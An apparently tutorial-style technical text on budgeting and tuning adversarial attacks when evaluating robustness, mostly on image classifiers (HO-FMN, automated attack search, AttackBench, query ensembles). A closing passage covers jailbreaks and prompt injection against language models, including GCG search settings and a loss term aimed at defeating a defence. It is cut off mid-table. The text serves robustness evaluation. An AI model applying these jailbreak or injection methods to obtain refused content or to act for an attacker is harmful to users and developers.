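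The search next runs the configuration with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best median so far is 12.5, and the model predicts 12.3 ± 0.1 for one configuration and 12.8 ± 1.0 for another. The expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.27, so the search runs the second. Its predicted median is worse, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual median could be much better.

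Model-based search can be only slightly better than random search. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared random search with a tree of Parzen estimators, a model-based method that favours settings more common among good results than among bad ones. On each of nine defences, each method tried 100 configurations on 100 images, with five repetitions. The model-based search found scores 1.3% better on average and 8.0% better on one defence. Yao and colleagues consider random search competitive, and it is simpler and easier to run in parallel.

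A grid search is still useful when the evaluator wants to see the full effect of one or two settings, such as κ in an attack on a detector. For more settings, random search is a sensible default, and a model-based search is worth the extra effort when each run takes a lot of compute.

### HO-FMN step by step

Mura and colleagues first made the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule replaceable in FMN, the minimum-norm attack. The loss can be cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR. The optimiser can be plain gradient descent with one of two step-size schedules, or Adam or AdaMax without a schedule. The three losses and four optimiser setups give 12 combinations.

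Each combination then gets its own 32-trial search over settings that include the step size, the weight decay, and either the momentum and dampening or Adam's two coefficients. The first eight trials use a Sobol sequence, a quasi-random method that spreads points more evenly than random sampling. The search picks the other 24 one at a time, using a Gaussian process fitted to the results. The score is the median L∞ distance over the images, and smaller is better. Mura and colleagues chose the median because a few very distant adversarial examples barely affect it.

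They ranked the 12 tuned combinations by median distance and ran the best three on 1,000 images that the search had not used. For comparison, they ran FMN with its original loss and settings, and APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR. For the three ImageNet models, they report only the first-ranked combination. The robust accuracies, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, were:

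| Model | Untuned FMN | Better of two APGD runs | First-ranked HO-FMN | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (CIFAR-10) | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| M2 | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| M3 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| M4 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| M5 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| M6 | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| M7 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| M8 | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
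| M9 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| M10 (ImageNet) | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | – |
| M11 | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | – |
| M12 | 61.4% | 59.4% | 58.8% | – |

Tuning lowered the robust accuracy measured with FMN on every model, by 1.9 to 3.9 points (2.6 on average). The comparison with APGD is closer. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses the best of three configurations on the test images, and the claimed win on M1 is a difference of one image in 1,000. The first-ranked configuration alone won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. APGD had two attempts per model, so neither count compares equal numbers of attempts.

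The winning configuration differed between models. Gradient descent with the DLR loss and a cosine schedule won on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, and four other combinations won on the rest of the 12 models. M10 and M12 had the same winning loss, optimiser and schedule, but the best step size was 0.08 for one and 10 for the other.

Not all of this variation reflects real differences between the models. On M1, the three best medians were 0.04807, 0.04818 and 0.04840. Mura and colleagues say each trial ran on a batch of 128 images. Judging by how fast M1's robust accuracy falls with the radius, a median over 128 images has a standard error of about 0.003, at least nine times the gaps between these medians. The ranking could still be reliable if every trial used the same images, but if the batches differed, it is mostly luck. On the test images, the configuration ranked third on M1 did better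 than the one ranked first.

Some of the winning settings are also at the edge of the search range. The best step size for M1 and M4 was 8/255, the smallest allowed. At that value the first step already moves every pixel by the full radius, so smaller steps were worth trying. For M12, the step size, momentum and dampening were all at the maximum allowed.

An earlier version of the search shows how much the result can depend on parts of the attack that the search doesn't tune. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, tuned FMN on the same nine CIFAR-10 models, using 100 images. On M1, measured robust accuracy ranged from 76% to 100% depending on the loss, optimiser and schedule, and every combination with cross-entropy did badly. On M5, gradient descent with a cosine schedule and cross-entropy gave 86%, but in the later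 paper the same combination gave 65.8% on the same model and ranked second. Between the two papers, the group had changed how the attack scales its gradient and sets its first radius, so cross-entropy's poor results in the earlier paper were at least partly due to something other than the loss.

### How long the search takes

One FMN run of 200 iterations on 128 images took 7.5 seconds on a single graphics card. A search of 32 such runs should take 239 seconds, and it took 263, so fitting the Gaussian process and choosing settings added about 10%. At 263 seconds per combination, searching all 12 takes about 53 minutes per model.

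Mura and colleagues also compare the time needed for a whole robustness curve. On 128 images, one tuned FMN run took about 5 seconds, while APGD with a five-step binary search over the radius took about 19. The median distances were 0.053 for FMN and 0.054 for APGD. This difference is smaller than the search's resolution of 0.004, which comes from halving an interval of 32/255 five times, so the two attacks perform about equally well. The 5 seconds exclude tuning. Tuned FMN saves 14 seconds per batch, so it takes about 2,400 images to recover the time spent on a single search. Recovering the time for all 12 searches would take about 28,500 images, more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. The possibility of finding a stronger attack is a better reason to tune than saving time.

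### Automated attack discovery

HO-FMN varies the parts of one attack. Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a tool by Yao and colleagues, searches over whole attacks and also modifies the model to make it easier to attack. This tool is unrelated to the A³ in the previous section.

The search space has three parts. The first is the attack and its settings. The eight available attacks include PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second is the loss, which has five possible formulas. These can be targeted or untargeted, and most can use either logits or probabilities. The third is a change to the network. The tool can remove a layer that only obscures the gradient, or keep a non-differentiable layer in the forward pass and substitute a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. It uses the modified network only to create images, which it then tests on the real one.

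The tool first tries every possible change to the network with a standard APGD attack and keeps the best. It then looks for an attack in several rounds:

| Round | Configurations | Images each | Attacks on single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

Successive halving tests all 64 configurations on 100 images, the best 16 on 200, and the best four on 400, then selects the best of those four. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 25,600 if all 64 configurations ran on 400 images. However, 100 images may be too few to identify the best configuration, so it could be eliminated in the first round.

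The tool repeats the search twice more, using only images that the attacks chosen so far have not broken. This favours attacks that complement each other. Suppose the first attack breaks images 1 to 4, a second breaks 1 to 3, and a third breaks only 5 and 6. The second breaks more images than the third, but none that the first missed, so the tool chooses the third.

The discovered attacks lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten of the 24 defences tested, and did about as well on the others. The gains came from unusual defences. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two methods' results differed by less than 0.1 points, which supports using a self-tuning attack such as AutoAttack alone on such models.

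The two largest gains required changing settings that the tool does not search over, the time limit in one case and the number of attacks in the other. The first defence combined k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 64.9%. The tool reduced this only to 63.6% with a limit of one second per image, but to 17.7% with a limit of 30 seconds, which allowed an attack that estimates gradients from many queries. The second defence used a detector, and its accuracy was 77.6% under AutoAttack, 39.5% under three attacks in sequence and 26.9% under eight.

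Its ranges also exclude some settings known to expose weaknesses. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ can only vary from 0 to 0.1, so the tool could not have repeated the sweeps that defeated feature squeezing and MagNet. It is safer to include too many options than too few. Yao and colleagues quadrupled the number of attack and loss pairs by adding useless ones, such as attacks that pick a random point. With 64 trials, average robust accuracy on eight defences rose from 9.96% to 10.30%, but with 96 trials it fell back to 9.97%.

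### How much tuning gained over library defaults

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the attack settings separately. They ran four attacks (PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and the one-step FGSM) with the default settings of two software libraries and took the lowest robust accuracy for each of nine defences. They then used the tool to choose among the same four attacks and tune their settings, while keeping each attack's original loss. The radius was 4/255.

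| Defence | Best default attack | Best tuned attack | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 47.1% | 47.0% | 0.1 |
| A2 | 13.4% | 6.7% | 6.8 |
| A3 | 35.9% | 30.3% | 5.6 |
| A4 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0.0 |
| A5 | 14.5% | 8.4% | 6.1 |
| A6 | 35.0% | 17.3% | 17.7 |
| A7 | 6.9% | 6.6% | 0.3 |
| A8 | 25.4% | 14.7% | 10.7 |
| A9 | 64.7% | 62.4% | 2.3 |

The average reduction is 5.5 percentage points. The largest is 17.7 points, which halves the measured robustness of defence A6. The paper's text gives these figures as 5.5% and 17.3%, but 17.3% is the accuracy that remained on A6.

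Tuned PGD was the strongest attack on seven of the nine defences. It typically used steps of about a tenth of the radius instead of a fortieth, and more than 60 iterations instead of 40. The tool could also add restarts and average gradients over random draws, so part of the gain comes from using more computation. Tuning made almost no difference on three defences, and an evaluator could not have identified them from the default results.

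### What to score

The score should match the claim. HO-FMN minimises the median distance, which was about 12/255 on M1, but the robust accuracies in the first table are for 8/255. A configuration can have the best median and still be worse at the smaller radius. Suppose two configurations find these L∞ distances on five images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) |
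|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 80% |
| Q | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 60% |

P has the better median, but Q gives the lower robust accuracy at 8/255. The median also cannot rank configurations when all of them break fewer than half the images, because it is then infinite for every one.

Counting successes within the stated radius avoids both problems, but on a small sample many configurations tie. Yao and colleagues break ties with a small term based on the cross-entropy. This helps only while some configuration can still break more images. After that, the tie-breaker alone determines the choice, and their tool sometimes picked a weak attack such as FGSM for second or third place.

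No attack in Yao's search space has a detector term in its loss, so the tool adapts to a detector only through the score it gives each attack, which counts only images that escape detection. Against one detector, the tool chose PGD with a weak loss because stronger attacks produced overconfident images that the detector flagged.

### One winner or the worst case for each input

An evaluator who wants to bound a defence's robust accuracy does not need to pick a winning configuration, because the per-input count uses the results from every configuration in the search. Mura and colleagues report results on the CIFAR-10 test images separately for each of their three configurations, so their runs may already support lower figures than those in the "Best of top three" column.

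Picking a single winner is right when the question concerns one attack, such as which of two attacks is stronger or what an attacker who can run only one configuration would achieve. The average over all configurations is unsuitable for either question, because adding poor configurations to the search would make the defence look more robust.

### When a separate tuning set is necessary

Suppose 50 configurations each break 40% of images in the long run, and an evaluator tries them all on the same 100 images. Chance moves each result by about 5 points either way. If the configurations succeed independently, the best one will break about 51 images. On new images it will break about 40%, so 51% overstates what an attacker would achieve with it. Real configurations tend to succeed on the same images, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

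To estimate the strength of one configuration or compare two attacks, the evaluator therefore needs to choose configurations on a tuning set and report results on other images. Neither set should come from the model's training data, where the model is often harder to attack than on new images. HO-FMN ranked its configurations on a separate tuning set, so the first-ranked ones had no advantage from the test images. But it then picked the best of three on the test images, which introduced some of that advantage.

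An upper bound on the robust accuracy of a deterministic model does not require a tuning set, because each successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, however the evaluator chose the settings. In the same example, the best configuration broke 51 of the 100 images, so robust accuracy on them is at most 49%. This bound is far too high, because almost every image is broken by at least one of the 50 independent configurations, which puts the per-input robust accuracy close to zero.

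Tuning on a few images can still save computation when the aim is a bound, because the evaluator then runs only the most promising configurations on the full test set. Successful attacks on the tuning images also count toward the bound if those images are part of the sample the claim covers.

### Randomised defences

When a defence randomises its output, a single wrong label may be due to chance. Suppose the model mislabels a certain altered image 5% of the time. An attack that checks the label at each of 100 iterations, and stops at the first error, has a 99.4% chance of reporting success even if it makes no progress. Each further configuration adds more chances of a random error, so the per-input count moves towards zero robust accuracy however strong the defence is.

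The remedy is to save the altered image and test it again with fresh random draws. Yao and colleagues test each image ten times and report the mean. If the evaluator also uses these scores to choose among configurations, the chosen configuration's images need to be tested again. Suppose 20 configurations each produce an image that the model mislabels 5% of the time, and the evaluator tests each image ten times. There is an 83% chance that at least one image scores 20% or more. Ten new tests of that image would give a score of 5% on average.

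### Comparing like with like

A tuned attack will usually beat an untuned one, even if the two are equally good. The tuned version of FMN beat the original on all 12 models, but it was tuned with up to 384 trials per model, while the original had one configuration and a fixed loss. This is good evidence that tuning FMN helps, but a similar win over a different attack at its default settings would be poor evidence that FMN is the better attack. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same tuning images and a similar amount of computation for their searches.

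The same applies to comparisons between defences, where the error can favour the defence the evaluator tuned against least. In Yao's results, the best default attack leaves defence A5 at 14.5%, and the best tuned attack leaves A8 at 14.7%. The defences would look nearly equal in a table that combined those two figures. Tuning the attack on A5 as well lowers it to 8.4%.

Running the same configuration against every defence can still give a misleading comparison. Default attacks put A3 and A6 within a point, at 35.9% and 35.0%, but after tuning they were 13 points apart. The search procedure should stay the same, including its ranges, number of trials and images, and each defence should face the configurations that the search finds for it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* did this by running 2,328 trained attackers against every agent, where earlier work had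 typically used 30 to 200.

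## Counting the cost and dividing a fixed budget

The number of queries an evaluation takes is a product:

queries = inputs × configurations × restarts × steps in the search over c × iterations × queries per iteration

For an attack that doesn't search over c, the number of search steps is 1. The MagNet sweep by Lu and colleagues shows how fast the product grows. On MNIST, they ran five attacks (plain Carlini-Wagner and EAD with four values of β) at each of nine values of κ, for a total of 45 runs. Each run had nine search steps of 1,000 iterations, so the sweep took up to 405,000 iterations per image, or 405 million for the 1,000 images.

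This figure assumes that no run stopped early and that one EAD run served both decision rules. One run can serve both because the rules only select from images it has already found. Running EAD separately for each rule would raise the total to 81 runs and 729,000 iterations per image.

The same formula gives the cost per image of other evaluations in earlier sections:

| Evaluation | Configurations | Restarts | Search steps | Iterations | Queries per image |
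|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten starting points | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| HO-FMN, all 12 searches | 384 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 153,600 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, original settings | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| MagNet sweep, MNIST | 45 | 1 | 9 | 1,000 | 810,000 |
| MagNet sweep, CIFAR-10 | 105 | 1 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,890,000 |

One Carlini-Wagner run at its original settings takes half as much compute as the whole MNIST sweep, so the loops inside an attack deserve as much attention as the number of configurations.

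The table assumes two queries per iteration. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack that use three, because they compute the gradients of two logits separately and so need a second backward pass. Query counts are also an imperfect guide to running time. In their CIFAR-10 tests, two nearly identical L∞ attacks from different libraries each made about 1,990 passes per image, but one took 282 seconds and the other 692. If computation is billed by the hour, it is worth timing a small batch first.

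### Fewer images and shorter runs

Testing fewer images leaves the attack as strong as before but makes the result less precise. If n randomly chosen images give a robust accuracy of p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 50%, the standard error is 5 points for 100 images, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.5 points for 10,000. Suppose a paper claims 60% and an evaluator measures 55%. With 100 images, the gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 images, it is about three. Adding images reduces only this sampling error and does not correct for a weak attack.

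Comparisons between two attacks on the same images are more precise, because only the images on which the attacks disagree affect the difference. If, out of 1,000 images, one attack breaks six that the other misses and misses two that the other breaks, the difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces compute by testing a fixed 25% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, running AutoAttack's attacks for 40 steps instead of 100, and leaving out FAB. The first two changes cut the gradient attacks' compute to a tenth. With 2,500 images, the standard error is at most 1 percentage point, which is acceptable for many purposes. The paper justifies the shorter runs by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that extra steps rarely break the rest.

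Giving every model the same short attack does not always make a comparison fair. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, at an L2 radius of 0.25. They counted an image as surviving if the correct class still scored higher than the class that had been its closest rival before the attack. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of correctly classified images survived 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% survived 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the same increase in steps lowered survival by only 2 points. These encoders were ordinary networks, and a drop as large as ViT-B/16's may be rarer among adversarially trained models, but an evaluator can check by running the longer attack on a small sample.

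The longer runs were expensive. All 42 encoders took 2.15 GPU-hours at 10 steps and 41.03 at 200.

### A coarse sweep before a fine one

For MagNet, an evaluator could start with 15 configurations, combining κ = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 with β = 0, 0.01 and 0.1. On 100 images these take 13.5 million iterations, a thirtieth of the full sweep. The MNIST defence was weakest at κ between 10 and 20, so this grid would probably have identified the range to search further.

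A hundred images are enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 90% one, but not 88% from 90%, so the evaluator should carry several of the leading configurations into the fine sweep. A coarse grid can also miss a peak narrower than its spacing, and the evaluator would see no sign of it in the results.

The search over c can also be shortened by starting from the c found at a neighbouring κ. In the earlier one-pixel example, the attack needs a c of 0.015 at κ = 10 and 0.02125 at κ = 15. If the search at κ = 15 starts with 0.015 as its largest failure and tries 0.03, 0.0225, 0.01875 and 0.0206, it locates the threshold to within 0.002 in four steps. On a real network, the old c may already succeed at the new κ, and the search then has to move down before it can narrow the range.

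### Stopping early and skipping broken images

A fixed-radius attack can stop at its first success without changing the result. A minimum-norm attack has to continue after its first success, because a later iteration may find a smaller perturbation. It can stop when the distance has not improved for some time, but it may then miss a late improvement. Some failing runs can also stop early without changing the result. If PGD uses a fixed step size and no randomness, and returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop until the end. *Stop Walking in Circles!* uses this to end such runs early.

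Skipping images that another configuration has already broken saves far more. Suppose the MagNet evaluator begins with κ = 15 and β = 0.1, which broke 902 of the 1,000 MNIST images. The other 44 configurations then run on at most 98 images each, and the sweep takes at most 48 million iterations instead of 405 million. The per-input robust accuracy is the same as in the full sweep. However, the later configurations run only on the hardest images, so their individual success rates mean little, and an evaluator who wants to pick the single best configuration can't skip images this way.

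AutoAttack saves computation in this way by passing only unbroken images to its next attack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), measured what each of its four attacks adds. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ radius of 8/255, with success as a share of all 1,000 images tested and queries averaged over them:

| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained: success | Queries | k-Winners-Take-All: success | Queries |
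|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained model, the two APGD attacks broke every image that the full set did, with about a fifth of the queries. Square Attack used half of the total queries and broke none of the 67.8% of images that reached it. It used about 5,000 queries, its limit, on each of those images, or an average of 3,393 across all images. FAB broke at most one extra image in 1,000 on each of the four models in the study, so leaving it out seems safe for similar models.

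Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full set of attacks on models suspected of obfuscating their gradients. But an evaluator may not know in advance which kind of model they have. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived the earlier attacks. Running it on a random 50 of those 244 would almost certainly have exposed the problem, using at most 250,000 queries. By comparison, running it on all 678 surviving images for the adversarially trained model took about 3.4 million queries.

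### AttackBench and the optimality index

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven budgets among the main reasons that published comparisons of attacks are unreliable. AttackBench therefore stops every attack after 2,000 queries per image and keeps the best adversarial example found by then, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

It then scores each attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the best curve that all the attacks can produce together. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found, and they draw the best curve from those distances. Let ε₀ be the radius at which this curve reaches zero. The optimality of an attack is

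(accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where accuracy means accuracy without an attack and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always finds the smallest known distance scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. Averaging over several models gives the attack's overall score.

The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The five images from the first section have best distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, so ε₀ is 1.5 and the area under the best curve is 0.72. If another attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9, the last counts as 1.5, the area is 0.80, and the optimality is (1.5 − 0.80)/(1.5 − 0.72), or about 90%.

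The index depends heavily on the most robust image. If both attacks needed a distance of 6.0 on the fifth image, ε₀ would be 6.0 and the same attack would score 98%, even though it does no better on the other four images. A difference of a point or two near the top of the scale can therefore correspond to a substantial difference in robust accuracy at a particular radius.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. On CIFAR-10, the best single attacks scored 98.4% in L0, 93.2% in L1, 92.9% in L2 and 97.6% in L∞. Since none reached 100%, combining attacks should give a tighter bound in every norm.

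Some of the largest differences between implementations of the same attack came from a single setting. In L1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%, because ART defaults to five random starts instead of one. APGD has to run at several radii to find a minimum distance, and the extra starts used up the 2,000 queries before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet in L∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss.

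An attack that scores low under the 2,000-query limit may still be strong with more queries. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally needs far more than 2,000, so Cinà and colleagues fitted its whole search over c into the limit. With nine search steps, each step would have had about 111 iterations.

### A greedy rule for dividing queries

AttackBench gives every attack the same limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* turns to the evaluator's own problem, which is how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. Scionis and colleagues start with nothing allocated and consider every affordable change, either adding an attack or giving more queries to one already chosen. They score each change by

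gain = (optimality after the change − optimality before it) ÷ queries added

They make the change with the largest gain, recompute the others and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

An example with four images and a budget of 800 queries shows the rule at work. Attack A can run for 200 or 400 queries, B for 400 and C for 200. They find these distances, where 1.0 is also ε₀:

| Option | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Optimality alone |
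|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 200 queries | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A, 400 queries | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70% |
| B, 400 queries | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 65% |
| C, 200 queries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 30% |

The rule first selects the short run of A, which gains 25 points per 100 queries, more than any other option. Next, C would add 30 points for 200 queries, or 15 per 100, while extending A would add 10 per 100 and B would add less than 4. The rule selects C, raising optimality to 80%, and then extends A, reaching 100% after 600 queries. B would then add nothing. An evaluator who had used all 800 queries on A and B, the two attacks that score highest individually, would have reached only 75%.

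The rule doesn't always find the best division. Suppose the budget is 400 queries and the only options are B and a new attack D, which gains 20 points for 100 queries. The rule picks D, which leaves too few queries to run B, and finishes at 20%. Running B alone would have reached 65%.

### How the ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They built their ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The pool contained minimum-norm attacks such as FMN, DDN and ALMA, and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Each attack could also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA could start from five random points. Each run used at most 1,000 queries. The rule produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble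 extends the previous one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

Restarts took much of the budget, including 8,700 queries in the 12,000-query L∞ ensemble. DDN had the highest score of any single L2 attack in AttackBench but received no queries in any L2 ensemble.

On the held-out models, this is how often each ensemble gave a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's at the usual radius:

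| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Mean difference at 12,000 | AutoAttack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| L∞ | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

The L2 result is less general than it looks. Three ImageNet models account for about two thirds of the total improvement, and none of the 13 held-out models was trained for L2 robustness. Five of the CIFAR-10 models used to build the ensembles were trained for it, one for L1 and L∞ as well. Of those five, the 12,000-query ensemble tied with AutoAttack on four and did 0.1 points worse on the other. In L∞, four of the five successes were ties. So AutoAttack is still hard to beat on models trained for the norm it tests, at least at the standard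 radius.

AutoAttack drops each image as soon as it breaks it, so it needs more queries to test a defence that appears more robust. An image takes at most 200 queries if the first attack breaks it and nearly 10,000 if it survives all four attacks. The printed figures fit a pattern of about 200 queries per image plus about 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy.

The ensembles use the same number of queries for every model, since a minimum-norm attack continues after its first success. For a completely broken defence, even the smallest ensemble uses about 20 times as many queries as AutoAttack, but it gives the whole robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten radii per model to approximate that curve. By the pattern above, this would take roughly 50,000 queries per image if the radii were spread evenly along the curve. Measured by optimality, which covers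 the whole curve, the 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞.

The existing attacks in the pool for these ensembles ran with their default hyperparameters, so a score of 99% means an ensemble came close to the best that mostly untuned attacks could do. The greedy rule doesn't require default hyperparameters, so an evaluator could enter FMN with three different step sizes as three attacks and use the rule to divide the queries among them.

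The pool also contains only gradient attacks. A defence that makes its gradients uninformative could defeat all of them, and the ensemble could still get a high optimality score. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully. The k-Winners-Take-All result above suggests keeping Square Attack as a separate check.

The 12,000 queries don't include those used to build the ensembles. Under the L∞ norm, four attacks (FMN, two versions of APGD and one other) could each have up to 15 runs of 1,000 queries, for a total of up to 60,000 queries per image. Over 17 models and 1,000 images, that is about a billion queries. Running that many makes sense for a benchmark that many people will reuse, and the ensembles did almost as well on held-out models as on those used to build them, with average optimality differing by at most 0.4 points. An evaluator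 with a single unusual defence would do better to use the queries to attack it.

### Rejecting a weak defence early

More queries can only lower measured robust accuracy, so an attack with few queries can be enough to reject a defence. Scionis and colleagues give the example of two CIFAR-10 models under L∞ attack. At a radius of 8/255, the first model kept 66.7% accuracy after 12,000 queries per image, while the second had fallen to 36.0% after 4,000. The second model's accuracy was also lower at every other radius. The evaluator can therefore drop it without running the remaining 8,000 queries per image, which are two thirds of the budget for that model.

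The saving is larger when there are many candidates. Suppose a team compares ten new defences with the one it already uses, and seven fall below it after 4,000 queries. Continuing to 12,000 with only the other three brings the total to 64,000 queries per image, compared with 120,000 for testing all ten in full.

A 4,000-query attack can rule out a candidate but can't confirm that it is robust. A candidate that still looks good at that point may be like ViT-B/16, whose accuracy collapsed when the attack ran longer. If a candidate is rejected for doing worse than another defence, the rejection is provisional, because the established model's 66.7% is also an upper bound and a better attack might push it below 36%. If a candidate is rejected for missing a fixed requirement, such as 50% accuracy at 8/255, the rejection is final for the images tested.

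The remaining budget still has to be divided among the candidates that survive the short attack. Huang and colleagues found that the survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would collapse after 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006). A quantity they call drift predicted this much better (0.811). Drift is how much further the 10-step attack lowers the correct class's lead than a single large step does, divided by the drop predicted from the gradient at the original image.

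For example, two models each start with a lead of 3 logits and a predicted drop of 4. On the first, one step lowers the lead by 2.5 and ten steps lower it by 2.9, so the drift is 0.4/4 = 0.1. On the second, the drops are 1.0 and 2.8, so the drift is 1.8/4 = 0.45. Both models still classify their images correctly after ten steps, and the second keeps a slightly larger lead. But the nine extra steps lowered the second model's lead by 1.8, compared with 0.4 for the first, so a longer attack is more likely to break the second.

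Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. The 11 encoders with the highest median drift were all among those 17. Choosing 11 by survival rate found only five of the 17, about as many as a random choice would. If every encoder takes the same compute to attack, testing all 42 briefly and the 11 with the highest drift in depth takes about 13 GPU-hours, compared with 41 for attacking all 42 in depth.

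High drift is a good reason to run a longer attack. Low drift, however, is weak evidence of robustness, because if a defence makes its gradients useless, ten steps will gain little over one, and 200 steps may gain no more than ten.

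## Language models and agents, where each attack run is expensive

A jailbreak gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in an email or other text that the model reads while working for someone else, so that the model acts for the attacker. Each attempt to find text that does either takes far more computation than an attempt to attack an image classifier.

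Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attack can't change a token by a small amount. The gradient can be used to choose candidate token swaps, but the attack has to try them to see whether they help. For each attempt, the target may also have to generate a full response, and a judge, usually another language model, may have to decide whether that response is harmful. Many attacks also use an attacker model to write the prompts. There is usually no perturbation radius, because the attacker may write anything.

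The main settings to tune are the number of attempts, the number of candidates per step, the sampling temperature and the weights in the loss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a gradient attack that takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 candidates in total, to find a 20-token suffix. Loss weights play the same role as in attacks on image models. To attack a defence that checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret key, Nasr and colleagues added a term for that check to the loss, with a weight of 1.5.

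Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At temperatures above zero, the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per prompt.

### Adding up the FLOPs

Attempts are as poor a measure of cost here as iterations are for image attacks. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. They use a standard approximation:

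FLOPs for a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A backward pass costs about twice as much. The cost of a step is the sum over the target, the attacker model and the judge. They applied this to three attacks:

| Attack | How it changes the prompt | Cost of one step |
|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | wraps the request in a randomly chosen template | one response and one judgement |
| PAIR | has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each refusal | the same, plus a pass through the attacker model |
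| GCG | swaps tokens in a suffix, guided by the gradient | the same as JailBroken, plus 128 candidates and a gradient |

Consider a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each. The response is 250 tokens long, the judge reads 2,000 tokens, and GCG's prompt and suffix together have 100. Ehghaghi and colleagues count GCG's gradient as three forward passes, which makes 131 with the candidates. In TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), one step costs:

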